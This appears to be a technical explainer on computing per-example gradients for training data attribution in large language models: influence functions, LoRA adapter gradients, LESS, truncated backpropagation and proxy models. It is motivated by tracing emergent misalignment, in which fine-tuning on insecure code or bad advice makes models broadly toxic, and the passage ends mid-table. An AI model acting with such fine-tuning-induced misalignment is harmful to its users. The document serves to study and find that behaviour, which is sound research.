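# Making per-example gradients affordable for attribution over large fine-tuning datasets

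## What per-example gradients measure and what they cost

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. For large language models, many of the practical methods use gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter, that shows how fast the model's error on some text would change if that parameter moved. A per-example gradient is the gradient for a single training example, and it describes how that example would change the model during training. An investigator scores each example by comparing its gradient with the gradient of the behaviour in question, then sorts the dataset by score. The obstacle is that a per-example gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so for a large model each one takes up gigabytes.

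Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can change the model in ways the dataset does not suggest. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned chat models on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. The models wrote insecure code, but they also became toxic and harmful on general prompts unrelated to programming, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that work, the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model. It did not arise from secure code, or from insecure code framed as teaching material, so the vulnerabilities alone do not seem to explain it.

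Training on bad medical advice has a similar effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares models trained on harmful answers to health questions with models trained on a matched set of good answers. It describes the resulting misalignment as infrequent but broad in content, so someone who samples a handful of answers could easily miss it.

Suppose a developer has such a model and wants to know which examples to remove. Screening the data for harmful content may not help much. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) uses three datasets of 6,000 examples each, which give wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful questions and answers, labelled all the training examples unsafe, so its labels cannot distinguish between them, although the probabilities behind the labels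 carry some signal. The examples still differ in effect. Removing one fifth of the career data lowered the share of misaligned answers by about 5 percentage points or raised it by almost 10, depending on which fifth was removed. Gradients are a way to find a fifth whose removal lowers that share, without retraining the model for each candidate.

### Losses, gradients and queries

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its loss on a text is low when it gave the right tokens high probability. In fine-tuning, an example $z$ is a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, and only the answer counts. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, take the average over the answer tokens:

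$$\ell(z;\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The per-example gradient $g(z) = \nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta)$ is the derivative of the loss on example $z$ with respect to all the parameters $\theta$. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters a small step against it, from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\, g(z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) sum over tokens instead of averaging. This makes the gradient 400 times larger for a 400-token answer and 40 times larger for a 40-token answer. Each gradient's direction stays the same, but any score that depends on magnitude will change.

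The query is the output or behaviour the investigator wants to trace, and the query gradient is the derivative of a number that represents it. If the query is a single text, that number is the loss on the text. No single text represents broad misalignment, so Paulo and colleagues built the number from many answers. They sampled 10 answers to each of 44 questions from the misaligned model, and a second model, Qwen 3 32B, scored every answer for alignment from 0 to 9. They subtracted each question's average score from the scores of its answers and used the differences to weight the gradients of the 440 answers. Aligned and misaligned answers get opposite signs, so features they share, such as being in English or giving advice at all, should largely cancel.

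### From two gradients to a score

Here the query gradient $q$ is the gradient of a loss that falls when the behaviour becomes more likely, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on training example $i$. One small training step on example $i$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the query's loss by roughly $-\eta\, q \cdot g_i$, so a positive dot product $q \cdot g_i$ means the example pushes the model towards the behaviour. TracIn, a 2020 method that many others build on, sums these dot products over checkpoints saved during training, weighting each by the learning rate.

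Examples with unusually large gradients can rank near the top for almost any query under this score. Dividing by both magnitudes gives the cosine, $q \cdot g_i / (\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert)$, which compares only directions. Chang and colleagues normalise to keep large gradients from dominating the rankings. LESS, a tool for selecting instruction-tuning data, does the same so that answer length does not decide the ranking through its effect on gradient size.

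Both scores describe a single step from where the model now stands. The influence function addresses a different question: where would training have ended up if example $i$ had carried slightly more weight? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the idea from robust statistics to modern machine learning. The derivation is short. Add weight $\epsilon$ on example $i$ to the average loss over $n$ training examples, and let $\theta^*(\epsilon)$ be the parameters that minimise the result. At a minimum the total gradient is zero:

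$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\,\ell_j(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i(\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + g_i = 0$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. So the parameters move at the rate $-H^{-1}g_i$, and by the chain rule the query's loss moves at the rate $-q^\top H^{-1} g_i$. Dropping the minus sign, so that a positive score again means a push towards the behaviour, leaves the influence score

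$$\mathcal{I}(i) = q^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) drops it, so readers comparing papers need to check the sign. Removing an example means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, which gives a predicted rise of $\mathcal{I}(i)/n$ in the query's loss. Setting $H$ to the identity matrix recovers the dot product.

Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the resistance of the other training examples. A single example has little effect on the parameters in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because moving them would sharply increase the loss on the other examples. In flat directions there is little resistance, so the inverse Hessian magnifies the example's gradient.

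A neural network's loss is completely flat in some directions, so $H$ has no inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual fix. It replaces $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, a relative of the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and adds a small constant $\lambda$, called the damping, to the diagonal of $G$. The formula becomes $q^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g_i$.

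A two-parameter model shows how much the three scores can differ. Suppose the query gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the training loss has curvature 4 along the first parameter and 0 along the second. Without damping, the formula would divide by zero. With $\lambda = 1$, it divides the first coordinate's contribution by 5 and the second's by 1.

| Example | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Influence, λ = 1 | Influence, λ = 0.5 |
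|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, −2) | 10 | 0.71 | 0.4 | −1.33 |
| B | (2, 1) | 5 | 1.00 | 1.8 | 2.89 |
| C | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.45 | 3.0 | 6.00 |

The dot product ranks A first because A's gradient is large. The cosine ranks B first because B's gradient points exactly along the query. The influence function ranks C first because C's gradient lies only in the direction that the rest of the data leaves unconstrained. Halving the damping $\lambda$ changes A's estimated effect from mildly promoting the behaviour to opposing it, and raising $\lambda$ to 100 would restore the dot product's order. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore affects the ranking, although the term is introduced for numerical convenience.

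### What a high score means

Koh and Liang tested the influence function on a simple model, a logistic regression trained on images of handwritten digits. They removed training images one at a time, retrained the model each time, and found that the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes.

The derivation assumes that there is a single minimum and that training has reached it, but neither is true of language models. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions poorly predict the results of retraining neural networks. They interpret the damped formula more narrowly, as an estimate of how the model would change if one example gained weight while the model's parameters, and its outputs on the rest of the data, stayed close to their current values. Under that interpretation, the scores should miss any large reorganisation that an example triggers during training.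 Sindlinger and colleagues add that the effect of leaving out one example, which the formula was originally meant to estimate, depends heavily on the randomness of retraining.

Per-example gradients can reflect the format of an answer more than the task. Kim and colleagues converted five question-answering benchmarks into seven answer formats (true or false, lettered options, JSON and so on), which gave 35 datasets in which task and format varied independently. After a correction for noise, gradients from different benchmarks with the same answer format had a cosine similarity near 0.4, while gradients from the same benchmark in different classes of format had one near zero. The pattern held in eight models from four families. If an investigator's query consists of free-text answers and the dataset mixes free text with code, gradient scores may well be higher for the free text for reasons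 unrelated to misalignment. This is less of a problem within a dataset of uniform advice, though examples there still differ in length and style.

To test the scores against known causes, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without a given grammatical construction or fact. They then checked whether attribution recovered the removed text. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. A high score is evidence that an example pushes the model in the right direction, but it does not reliably indicate why.

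### Why training supplies only sums

Training computes gradients at every step, but per-example gradients are hard to obtain because training handles examples in batches and needs only the batch's total. *Efficient Computation of Hessian Matrices in TensorFlow* (2019) demonstrates this with a four-parameter linear model, where requesting the gradients of two examples together returns one vector, the sum of the two gradients.

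The summing happens inside a matrix multiplication. Take one linear layer, which turns an input vector $a$ into an output $s = Wa$. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients by working backwards from the loss, delivers for each token the derivative $\delta$ of the loss with respect to $s$. That token's contribution to the gradient of $W$ is the outer product $\delta a^\top$, the matrix with entry $\delta_k a_l$ in row $k$ and column $l$. Software stacks the vectors of the whole batch into two matrices and multiplies them once:

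$$\nabla_W = \sum_{i}\sum_{t}\delta_{i,t}\,a_{i,t}^\top$$

The inner sum, over the tokens $t$ of example $i$, is the per-example gradient for that layer. The multiplication computes both sums at once, so it never forms this gradient separately.

The simplest way to get per-example gradients is to use batches of one. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, notes that this takes the same order of arithmetic operations but performs very poorly in practice, because the hardware gets its speed from processing many examples in parallel. The alternative is to keep the larger batch and compute each example's gradient from values available during an ordinary backward pass. *R&B* (2025), a paper on balancing mixtures of training data, recovers the exact per-example gradients of a linear layer by multiplying the layer's input $a$ and the gradient at its output $\delta$ for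 each example.

### Computing, storing, comparing

The expense of attribution has three parts, and they respond to different remedies.

Computing per-example gradients takes a forward and a backward pass for every training example, which is about the work of one epoch of fine-tuning, plus any overhead from losing batching. A careful implementation can keep that overhead small. The optimiser in *ZEMA* (Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz, 2026) needs the spread of the per-example gradients at every training step. A direct implementation took 1.59 times as long per step as AdamW, a standard optimiser, and a better one took 1.046 times as long. However, attribution for future queries has to keep the gradients, whereas *ZEMA* can discard each one as soon as it has contributed to the spread.

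Per-example gradients of a large model are impractical to store. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) puts one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 GB in half precision (two bytes per entry). At that size, the gradients for a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples take up 96 TB. Even the gradients of a single batch of 16 examples would take up 256 GB, more than three times the memory of an 80 GB graphics processor.

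A linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, so each example's gradient for that layer has 16.8 million entries. An 8-billion-parameter model has as many parameters as about 477 such layers.

| What the gradient covers | Entries | Size per example | Size for 6,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 4,096 × 4,096 layer | 16.8 million | 33.6 MB | 201 GB |
| An 8-billion-parameter model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 96 TB |
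| OLMo 2 32B, an open model | about 31 billion | 62.4 GB | 374 TB |

Storing uncompressed gradients for pretraining data is infeasible. At 16 GB per passage, the 365 million passages in the corpus that Chang and colleagues searched would take almost 6 exabytes. Uncompressed storage is also impractical for fine-tuning sets, but they are small enough for compression to help. Reducing the size by a factor of a thousand brings 96 TB down to 96 GB, which fits on a laptop.

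Third, the investigator must compare the training gradients with each query. A graphics processor can quickly multiply 8 billion pairs of numbers 6,000 times, but it must first receive the gradients from storage. A drive that reads 5 GB per second would need more than five hours to deliver 96 TB, and would have to deliver it again for the next query. Without stored gradients, the investigator must recompute all of them instead. Grosse and colleagues identify this recomputation as one of two bottlenecks of influence functions, and they reduce it by handling dozens of queries in the same pass. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that influence scores for 1,000 training examples took 1,161 seconds, in experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. If the time grows in proportion to the number of examples, 6,000 would take just under two hours.

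The other bottleneck that Grosse and colleagues name is the inverse Hessian. For $p$ parameters the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and Koh and Liang say that the work of forming and inverting it grows with $np^2 + p^3$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For the single layer above, the Hessian would have 280 trillion entries and fill 563 TB, so nobody computes it. The usual substitute is EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation of curvature that needs only matrices about as large as the layer itself. Researchers often treat its scores on uncompressed gradients as the reference for methods that need fewer resources. Applying the inverse once to the query gradient, then taking the dot product of the result with each training gradient, also avoids applying the inverse to every training example.

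Backward passes take little time by comparison. Heo and colleagues report that computing a gradient, compressing it and writing it to disk takes 0.247 seconds per example for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on one NVIDIA B200 processor, or about 25 minutes for 6,000 examples. Compression therefore helps mainly with storage and later comparisons, but it may change the ranking.

### How to tell whether a ranking is right

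Nobody knows the true contribution of each example, so researchers test rankings indirectly. The common tests measure different things, and a ranking based on compressed gradients can pass one test and fail another.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), defined in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), measures how well attribution scores predict the results of retraining. To compute it, researchers train a fresh model on each of many random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and record each model's output on the query. They then predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that model's subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded outputs. It is 1 if the scores put the retrained models in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are useless. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models give a stable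 figure, which is feasible for a small model but impractical for a large one.

Low LDS values are normal. In *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. Uncompressed EK-FAC influence scores reached an LDS of 0.257. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run and needs much more compute, reached 0.983. Most of the gap between 0.257 and 1 therefore comes from relying on one checkpoint and an approximate Hessian, before any compression.

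The LDS also assumes that contributions add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a small example where they do not. Training data groups 1 and 2 form one pair, groups 3 and 4 form another, and the model succeeds only if it is trained on at least one group from each pair. By symmetry, all four groups should get the same score. Adding the scores therefore predicts the same result for groups 1 and 2 as for groups 1 and 3, although the model fails with the first combination and succeeds with the second.

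When retraining hundreds of models is impractical, Heo and colleagues instead measure agreement with the EK-FAC ranking. Across their GPT-2 configurations, agreement near the top of the ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the LDS. This makes it a reasonable substitute at that scale, but it cannot reveal errors in EK-FAC itself.

The tail-patch score needs no retraining. Chang and colleagues take the finished model, train it for one more step on a single top-ranked example, and measure how much the probability of the query text rises. They average this increase over the ten highest-ranked examples for each query and then over all queries. The test is direct and takes little compute, but it measures what an example adds to a model that has already learned from the whole dataset, which may differ from what the model would lack if that example had been left out of training. It also covers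 only the ten highest-ranked examples for each query.

Detection AUC requires knowing which examples are bad. Kowal and colleagues mix equal numbers of benign and misaligned examples and keep the labels. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Once the scores exist, calculating it takes almost no compute. However, it treats all bad examples as equally bad, and it is undefined on a dataset consisting entirely of bad advice.

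Removal-and-retraining is the test closest to the developer's actual problem. It removes the highest-scoring examples, retrains the model, and compares its misalignment rate (the share of answers to a fixed set of questions that a judge scores as misaligned) with the rate after removing the same number of examples at random. Removing the lowest-scoring examples should have the opposite effect. Because training runs vary, Paulo and colleagues repeated each experiment with 12 combinations of random initialisation and data order. A higher AUC doesn't always mean a larger effect on this test. When they mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard identified the bad advice with an AUC of 0.9998, against 0.9171 for EK-FAC, but filtering by the EK-FAC scores changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard's.

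## Choosing which parameters to differentiate

The most direct way to shrink a per-example gradient is to differentiate fewer parameters. The usual choices are a small adapter attached to the model, the model's last few layers, or a smaller model in place of the large one. An adapter mainly saves storage. Stopping at the last few layers also avoids most of the backward pass, and a smaller model reduces the computation in the forward pass as well.

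### The gradient of an adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

$$W = W_0 + sBA$$

For a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, $A$ is an $r \times n$ matrix and $B$ is an $m \times r$ matrix. The rank $r$ is far smaller than $m$ or $n$, and $s$ stays fixed during training.

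Let $G$ be the full gradient, the derivative of one example's loss with respect to $W$. Moving $B$ by a small amount $dB$ and $A$ by a small amount $dA$ changes $W$ by $s(dB\,A + B\,dA)$, ignoring the tiny product of the two. Write $\langle X, Y\rangle$ for the dot product of two matrices, entry by entry. The loss then changes by

$$\langle G,\; s(dB\,A + B\,dA)\rangle = \langle sGA^\top, dB\rangle + \langle sB^\top G, dA\rangle$$

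The adapter's gradients are the factors that multiply $dB$ and $dA$:

$$\nabla_B = sGA^\top \qquad\qquad \nabla_A = sB^\top G$$

Multiplying $G$ by $A^\top$ reduces its $n$ columns to $r$, and multiplying it by $B^\top$ reduces its $m$ rows to $r$. The adapter gradient is therefore a projection of the full gradient through the current $A$ and $B$. *AltLoRA* (2025), a paper on training adapters, describes this as an implicit compression of the full gradient.

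Software never has to build $G$. One token with input $a$ and output derivative $\delta$ contributes $\delta a^\top$ to $G$, so it contributes $s\,\delta(Aa)^\top$ to $\nabla_B$ and $s\,(B^\top\delta)a^\top$ to $\nabla_A$. For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer of the previous section, and for a model with 477 such layers, the sizes in half precision are:

| What the gradient covers | Entries per layer | One layer, 6,000 examples | 477 layers, 6,000 examples |
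|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight matrix | 16,777,216 | 201 GB | 96 TB |
| Adapter of rank 32 | 262,144 | 3.1 GB | 1.5 TB |
| Adapter of rank 1 | 8,192 | 98 MB | 47 GB |

The saving in computation is much smaller. Running a layer forwards, passing $\delta$ back through it and forming its weight gradient each take about the same amount of arithmetic. An adapter greatly reduces the arithmetic for the weight gradient but does not change the other two steps, so it saves at most a third of the work.

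### What the projection discards

*Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026), a paper on optimisers, works out exactly which part of the gradient an adapter can express. Let $P_B$ be the projection onto the column space of $B$ and $P_A$ the projection onto the row space of $A$. The part that drops out is

$$(I - P_B)\,G\,(I - P_A)$$

A component of the gradient disappears only if it lies outside both spaces, but most directions do. At rank 32, the adapter can change the layer's weights in 32 × (4,096 + 4,096 − 32) = 261,120 independent directions out of 16.8 million, so a gradient pointing in a random direction would keep about 1.6% of its squared length.

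Real gradients may keep more of their length, because much of it can lie in a few directions. According to *LoRA-GA²* (2026), which proposes a better initialization for adapters, the usual random initialization makes the projection generic, and the projection's quality depends on whether $A$ preserves the dominant directions. Training should help on the output side. $B$ starts at zero and, under plain gradient descent, accumulates steps of $-\eta s\,GA^\top$, so its columns align with the output directions of the training gradients.

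For attribution, the dot product matters more than the length. Substituting the two formulas gives the adapter's dot product between a query gradient $G_q$ and a training gradient $G_i$:

$$s^2\,\langle\, G_q A^\top A + BB^\top G_q,\; G_i\,\rangle$$

This is the full dot product with the query gradient reweighted by $A^\top A$ on one side and $BB^\top$ on the other. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) shows that training LoRA with a frozen $A$ is equivalent to full fine-tuning with gradients perturbed by $s^2A^\top A$. If the entries of $A$ are random and independent with mean zero, $A^\top A$ is on average a multiple of the identity, so the $B$ part of the score estimates the full dot product up to scale, with noise that shrinks as the rank grows. At rank 1 the estimate is very coarse, because two tokens can match through $B$ only if both of their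 inputs have a component along the single row of $A$.

### Zero factors and rescaled factors

LoRA training usually starts with a random $A$ and with $B$ equal to zero, so that the adapter changes nothing at first. Since $\nabla_A = sB^\top G$, the gradient of $A$ is then exactly zero for every example. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) addresses this in a related setting, where gradients are used to choose which adapter parameters to train. At initialisation the gradient rule gave all of $A$ zero importance, so comparing it with random choice also changed the pool of candidates. The paper therefore compared the two rules within $B$ alone. Similarly, if an investigator attaches a fresh adapter to a finished model and differentiates it immediately, half of the stored numbers will be zeros.

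A less obvious difficulty is that $A$ and $B$ are not unique. Multiplying $A$ by $c$ and dividing $B$ by $c$ leaves their product, and hence the model, unchanged, but it multiplies $\nabla_B$ by $c$ and divides $\nabla_A$ by $c$. The dot product becomes $c^2$ times the original contribution of $B$ plus $1/c^2$ times that of $A$. *LoRA-TSD* (2026) gives the rule for the general case, where an invertible $r \times r$ matrix replaces $c$.

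Rescaling can reverse a ranking. Suppose one training example gets 3 from $B$ and −1 from $A$, for a score of 2, while another gets 1 and 0.5, for a score of 1.5. Halve $A$ and double $B$, and the scores become −3.25 and 2.25. The first example has gone from promoting the behaviour to opposing it, in a model that gives the same answers as before. Cosine similarity doesn't remove the problem, because $c$ also changes how much each factor counts towards the length. (Rotating the factors is harmless for both scores.)

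The practical effect of this is clearer for other uses of gradients. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rewrote trained models in forms that compute the same function and checked whether decisions based on gradient size changed. In the worst of 14 pruning tests, two equivalent versions of one sentiment classifier differed in 4 of the 22 attention heads removed, and scored 50.92% and 94.84% after pruning. Kim tested pruning, clipping and adapter rank selection rather than rankings of training examples, but a plain dot product of adapter gradients has the same weakness. One of Kim's remedies is to balance the paired factors before measuring anything. Another option is to compare the expressible parts of the two full gradients, which depend on the adapter only through the column space of $B$ and the row space of $A$. Once $A$ and $B$ have full rank, the factor gradients and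 two small $r \times r$ inverses are enough to compute this score.

Whether a remedy is desirable depends on the adapter's role. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) shows that most common optimisers also update the model differently when the same weights are factored differently. If the adapter was trained in the original fine-tuning run, its factors therefore influenced each example's effect on the model, and a score that depends on them reflects that influence. If the adapter only stands in for a fully fine-tuned model, the scale of its factors corresponds to nothing in the training run under investigation.

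### Adapters that carried the fine-tuning

When a developer fine-tunes with LoRA, training updates only $A$ and $B$, so the adapter gradient covers every trained parameter. The discarded part of $G$ has no effect on those updates. Quirke and colleagues recommend that developers who control the training deliberately train an adapter, run attribution on it, and adjust its rank to suit the budget. When their library, Bergson, loads an adapter, it differentiates only the adapter's parameters.

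In this setting, they also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on biosecurity text through rank-32 adapters, scored every token with MAGIC, and retrained without the top-scoring tenth of tokens. Loss on the biosecurity evaluation rose by 0.062, against 0.003 when they removed a random tenth. This supports using MAGIC for attribution with adapters, but it is weak evidence for the one-checkpoint scores, which take less compute.

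Those lower-compute scores can be poor even when every trained parameter is differentiated. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. In one test with 50 documents per fact, plus distractors that imitated the query's wording, the plain dot product recovered about 1% of the right documents. Recall rose to 100% when they replaced the usual loss with one that does not shrink the gradients of tokens the model already predicts confidently, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Both scores came from the same adapter, so its gradients must have already contained the necessary information. An investigator who gets poor results from a LoRA-trained model should probably suspect the score before the adapter.

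### LESS: an adapter as a stand-in

A fully fine-tuned model has no adapter, so an investigator who wants adapter gradients must create one. This approach follows *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a data selection method. *LESS* aims to pick the 5% of a large instruction dataset that would most improve a model on a target task, given only a few examples of the task. The procedure for Llama 2 7B is as follows.

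1. **Warm-up.** Train a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of the data for four epochs and save a checkpoint after each. The adapter has rank 128, covers the attention matrices and contains 135 million parameters, 1.95% of the model.
2. **Gradients.** At each checkpoint, compute the adapter gradient of every training example and turn it into the step that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would take. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. After adding the example's gradient to both averages, it steps along $\Gamma = m/\sqrt{v+\epsilon}$, entry by entry, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant.
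3. **Compression.** Multiply each of these vectors by a random matrix of +1s and −1s, which leaves 8,192 numbers, and save the result. Treat the plain gradients of the query texts the same way, and average them within each subtask.
4. **Scoring.** Take the cosine between query and training features at each checkpoint, weight it by the learning rate $\eta_k$, and add up the four results: $\sum_k \eta_k \cos(q_k, \Gamma_k)$. An example's final score is its best across the subtasks.
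5. **Training.** Fine-tune the target model on the top 5%.

Only the training gradient is converted into an Adam update, because only the training example changes the parameters. The query gradient measures how that change affects the query's loss. The warm-up supplies Adam's running averages and moves $B$ away from zero.

Computing gradients for about 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one A100 processor, and the saved features filled 17.7 GB. Selecting data for a task then took less than a minute. The adapter shortens each gradient vector about 50-fold, and the random projection shortens it roughly another 16,000-fold. Without the projection, the four sets of adapter gradients would fill about 290 TB.

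Selected data beat a random 5% by 3.7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 3.5 on multilingual question answering and by 2.6 on a set of reasoning tasks. The warm-up appears to be essential. Gradients from the original Llama 2 7B gave an average of 46.2, hardly better than the 46.0 of random selection, while a warm-up on 5% of the data gave 49.3 and a warm-up on all of it gave 50.5. The original model came without Adam's averages, so Xia and colleagues had to use plain gradients for it, and the missing warm-up wasn't the only difference. But plain gradients still averaged 49.7 in a separate test with a full warm-up, so the optimiser can explain only a little of the gap. Using one checkpoint instead of four lowered the average from 49.3 to 47.8. Cutting the projection from 8,192 numbers to 1,024 lowered the score by 1.3 points in a single run.

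These results support the stand-in less than they seem to. The procedure allows full fine-tuning in the last step, but Xia and colleagues trained their final models with LoRA too, so they showed only that one adapter's gradients can select data for another adapter. Their ablations of warm-up, checkpoints, optimiser and projection all keep the adapter in place, so they don't test whether its gradients predict what full fine-tuning would do.

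Later work has mostly kept this choice. *QLESS* (Ananta, Adilazuarda et al., 2025) reran LESS on newer models and found smaller gains over random selection. The scores were 71.3 against 70.4 for Qwen 2.5 7B (standard deviation 2.2) and 66.2 against 64.7 for Llama 3.1 8B (standard deviation 1.4). *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small text encoder to rank examples, using cosines of adapter gradients as the ground truth, so any error from the adapter passes into the encoder. The direct test would be to rank one dataset with full gradients and again with adapter gradients, then fully fine-tune models without the top examples from each ranking. Until someone does this for broad misalignment, the adapter is only a reasonable guess when the original run trained all the weights.

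### Only the last blocks

A transformer language model is a stack of similar blocks, and backpropagation runs through them from last to first. An investigator who needs gradients only for the last few blocks can stop backpropagation after computing those, but the forward pass still has to run through the whole stack.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used this shortcut in SimpleLoRIF, their method for filtering datasets of around a million examples. To find the version that needed the least compute and still worked, they varied the number of blocks, the number of tokens read per example, the size of the model that computes the gradients, and the projection dimension. To test the method, they trained a model, noted which mathematics test problems it could newly solve, and checked whether those problems had gradients close to those of some training example. The AUC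 was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and six or eight added little.

The other changes were less useful. Changing the projection dimension had little effect on either AUC or speed. Reading fewer tokens worked on this data, but Reddy and colleagues doubted that it would work on longer documents. Using a smaller model reduced quality too much.

The reported speedup for the four-block version is 91.53%. A full backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so skipping nearly all of it can cut the total time by at most two thirds. If the figure means 91.53% less time, something else must also contribute, most likely the larger batches that fit in memory once the software no longer keeps activations for the lower blocks. If it means 1.92 times the speed, the time falls by about 48%.

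The choice of four blocks therefore rests on a mathematics task where even the chosen setting was far from perfect. Other evidence supports using different layers. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) found the middle attention layers more useful than the first or the last. They added noise to the training data of language-understanding tasks, scored the examples with separate groups of layers, removed the 30% with the lowest scores and retrained. They tested models from RoBERTa-Large to Mistral 7B, with ten random seeds for each set-up.

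Earlier work had favoured the first layers because of cancellation, which occurs when the examples' gradients for a weight are large but point in opposite directions. Training then hardly moves the weight, but the weight still adds large terms to the influence scores. Vitel and Chhabra found that cancellation was an unreliable guide to which layers work. They also found that ranking the examples separately by each layer's scores and then combining the ranks often worked better than adding up the raw scores, which lets a layer with large gradients dominate the total.

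Neither study establishes which parameters to differentiate when tracing misalignment to training examples. A single rank-one adapter can induce misalignment, and if that adapter is in a middle block, the last four blocks contain none of the parameters that changed. The adapter would still affect the gradients in those blocks by changing the activations that reach them, but this effect might not distinguish one training example from another. For a LoRA-trained model, it seems safer to differentiate the whole adapter first and drop layers only if the ranking of examples stays much the same.

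### A smaller model in place of the large one

Another option is to compute every gradient in a smaller model and apply the ranking to the large one. Xia and colleagues tried this with the Pythia family, selecting data to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model on multilingual question answering. Random selection and gradients from a 14-million-parameter model both scored 27.2. Gradients from a 410-million-parameter model scored 28.0, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model scored 30.9. The smallest model seems not to have helped, though they ran each setting only once.

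Misalignment may be harder still for a small proxy. Reddy and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Coder models that hadn't been trained on the insecure code and tested how well similarity to the gradients of harmful answers separated insecure from secure code. The AUC was 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters, almost exactly chance. It rose to 0.590 at 14 billion but fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. The misaligned version of the 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.604, so fine-tuning improved the separation at that size.

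In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) build a small model from the large one instead of using an existing related model. Their method, IProX, replaces each weight matrix with a product of two thin matrices, which reduces the computation in the forward pass. LoRA doesn't reduce it, because it keeps the full matrix and adds a product to it.

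The obvious way to find the thin matrices is a truncated singular value decomposition, which gets as close as possible to the original weights. In a small test network this preserved the loss fairly well while the influence scores deteriorated much faster. Chen and colleagues therefore weight the errors. Replacing $W$ with $W + E$ changes an example's loss by about $\delta^\top E a$, so they keep the average square of that quantity small:

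$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^\top E a)^2\big] \approx \big\lVert C_\delta^{1/2}\, E\, C_a^{1/2} \big\rVert_F^2$$

Here $C_a$ and $C_\delta$ are the averages of $aa^\top$ and $\delta\delta^\top$ over a sample of data, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The weighting makes an error count for more where inputs are usually large and the loss is sensitive. The solution is to take the singular value decomposition of $C_\delta^{1/2} W C_a^{1/2}$, keep the largest singular values and undo the weighting.

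Errors still build up from layer to layer, so a second stage briefly trains the proxy to bring its gradients closer to the large model's full gradients, projected through the thin matrices with the same formulas as for an adapter. A further loss term keeps the proxy's output probabilities close to the large model's. The two stages together use 1% of the data. Without the second stage, a half-size proxy for Llama 3.2 3B lost 3.3 points on multilingual question answering.

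To test the method, Chen and colleagues selected 5% of an instruction dataset with each proxy, fully fine-tuned the large model on it, and averaged the results of three benchmarks:

| Large model | Its own gradients | Ready-made small model | Largest IProX proxy | Smallest IProX proxy |
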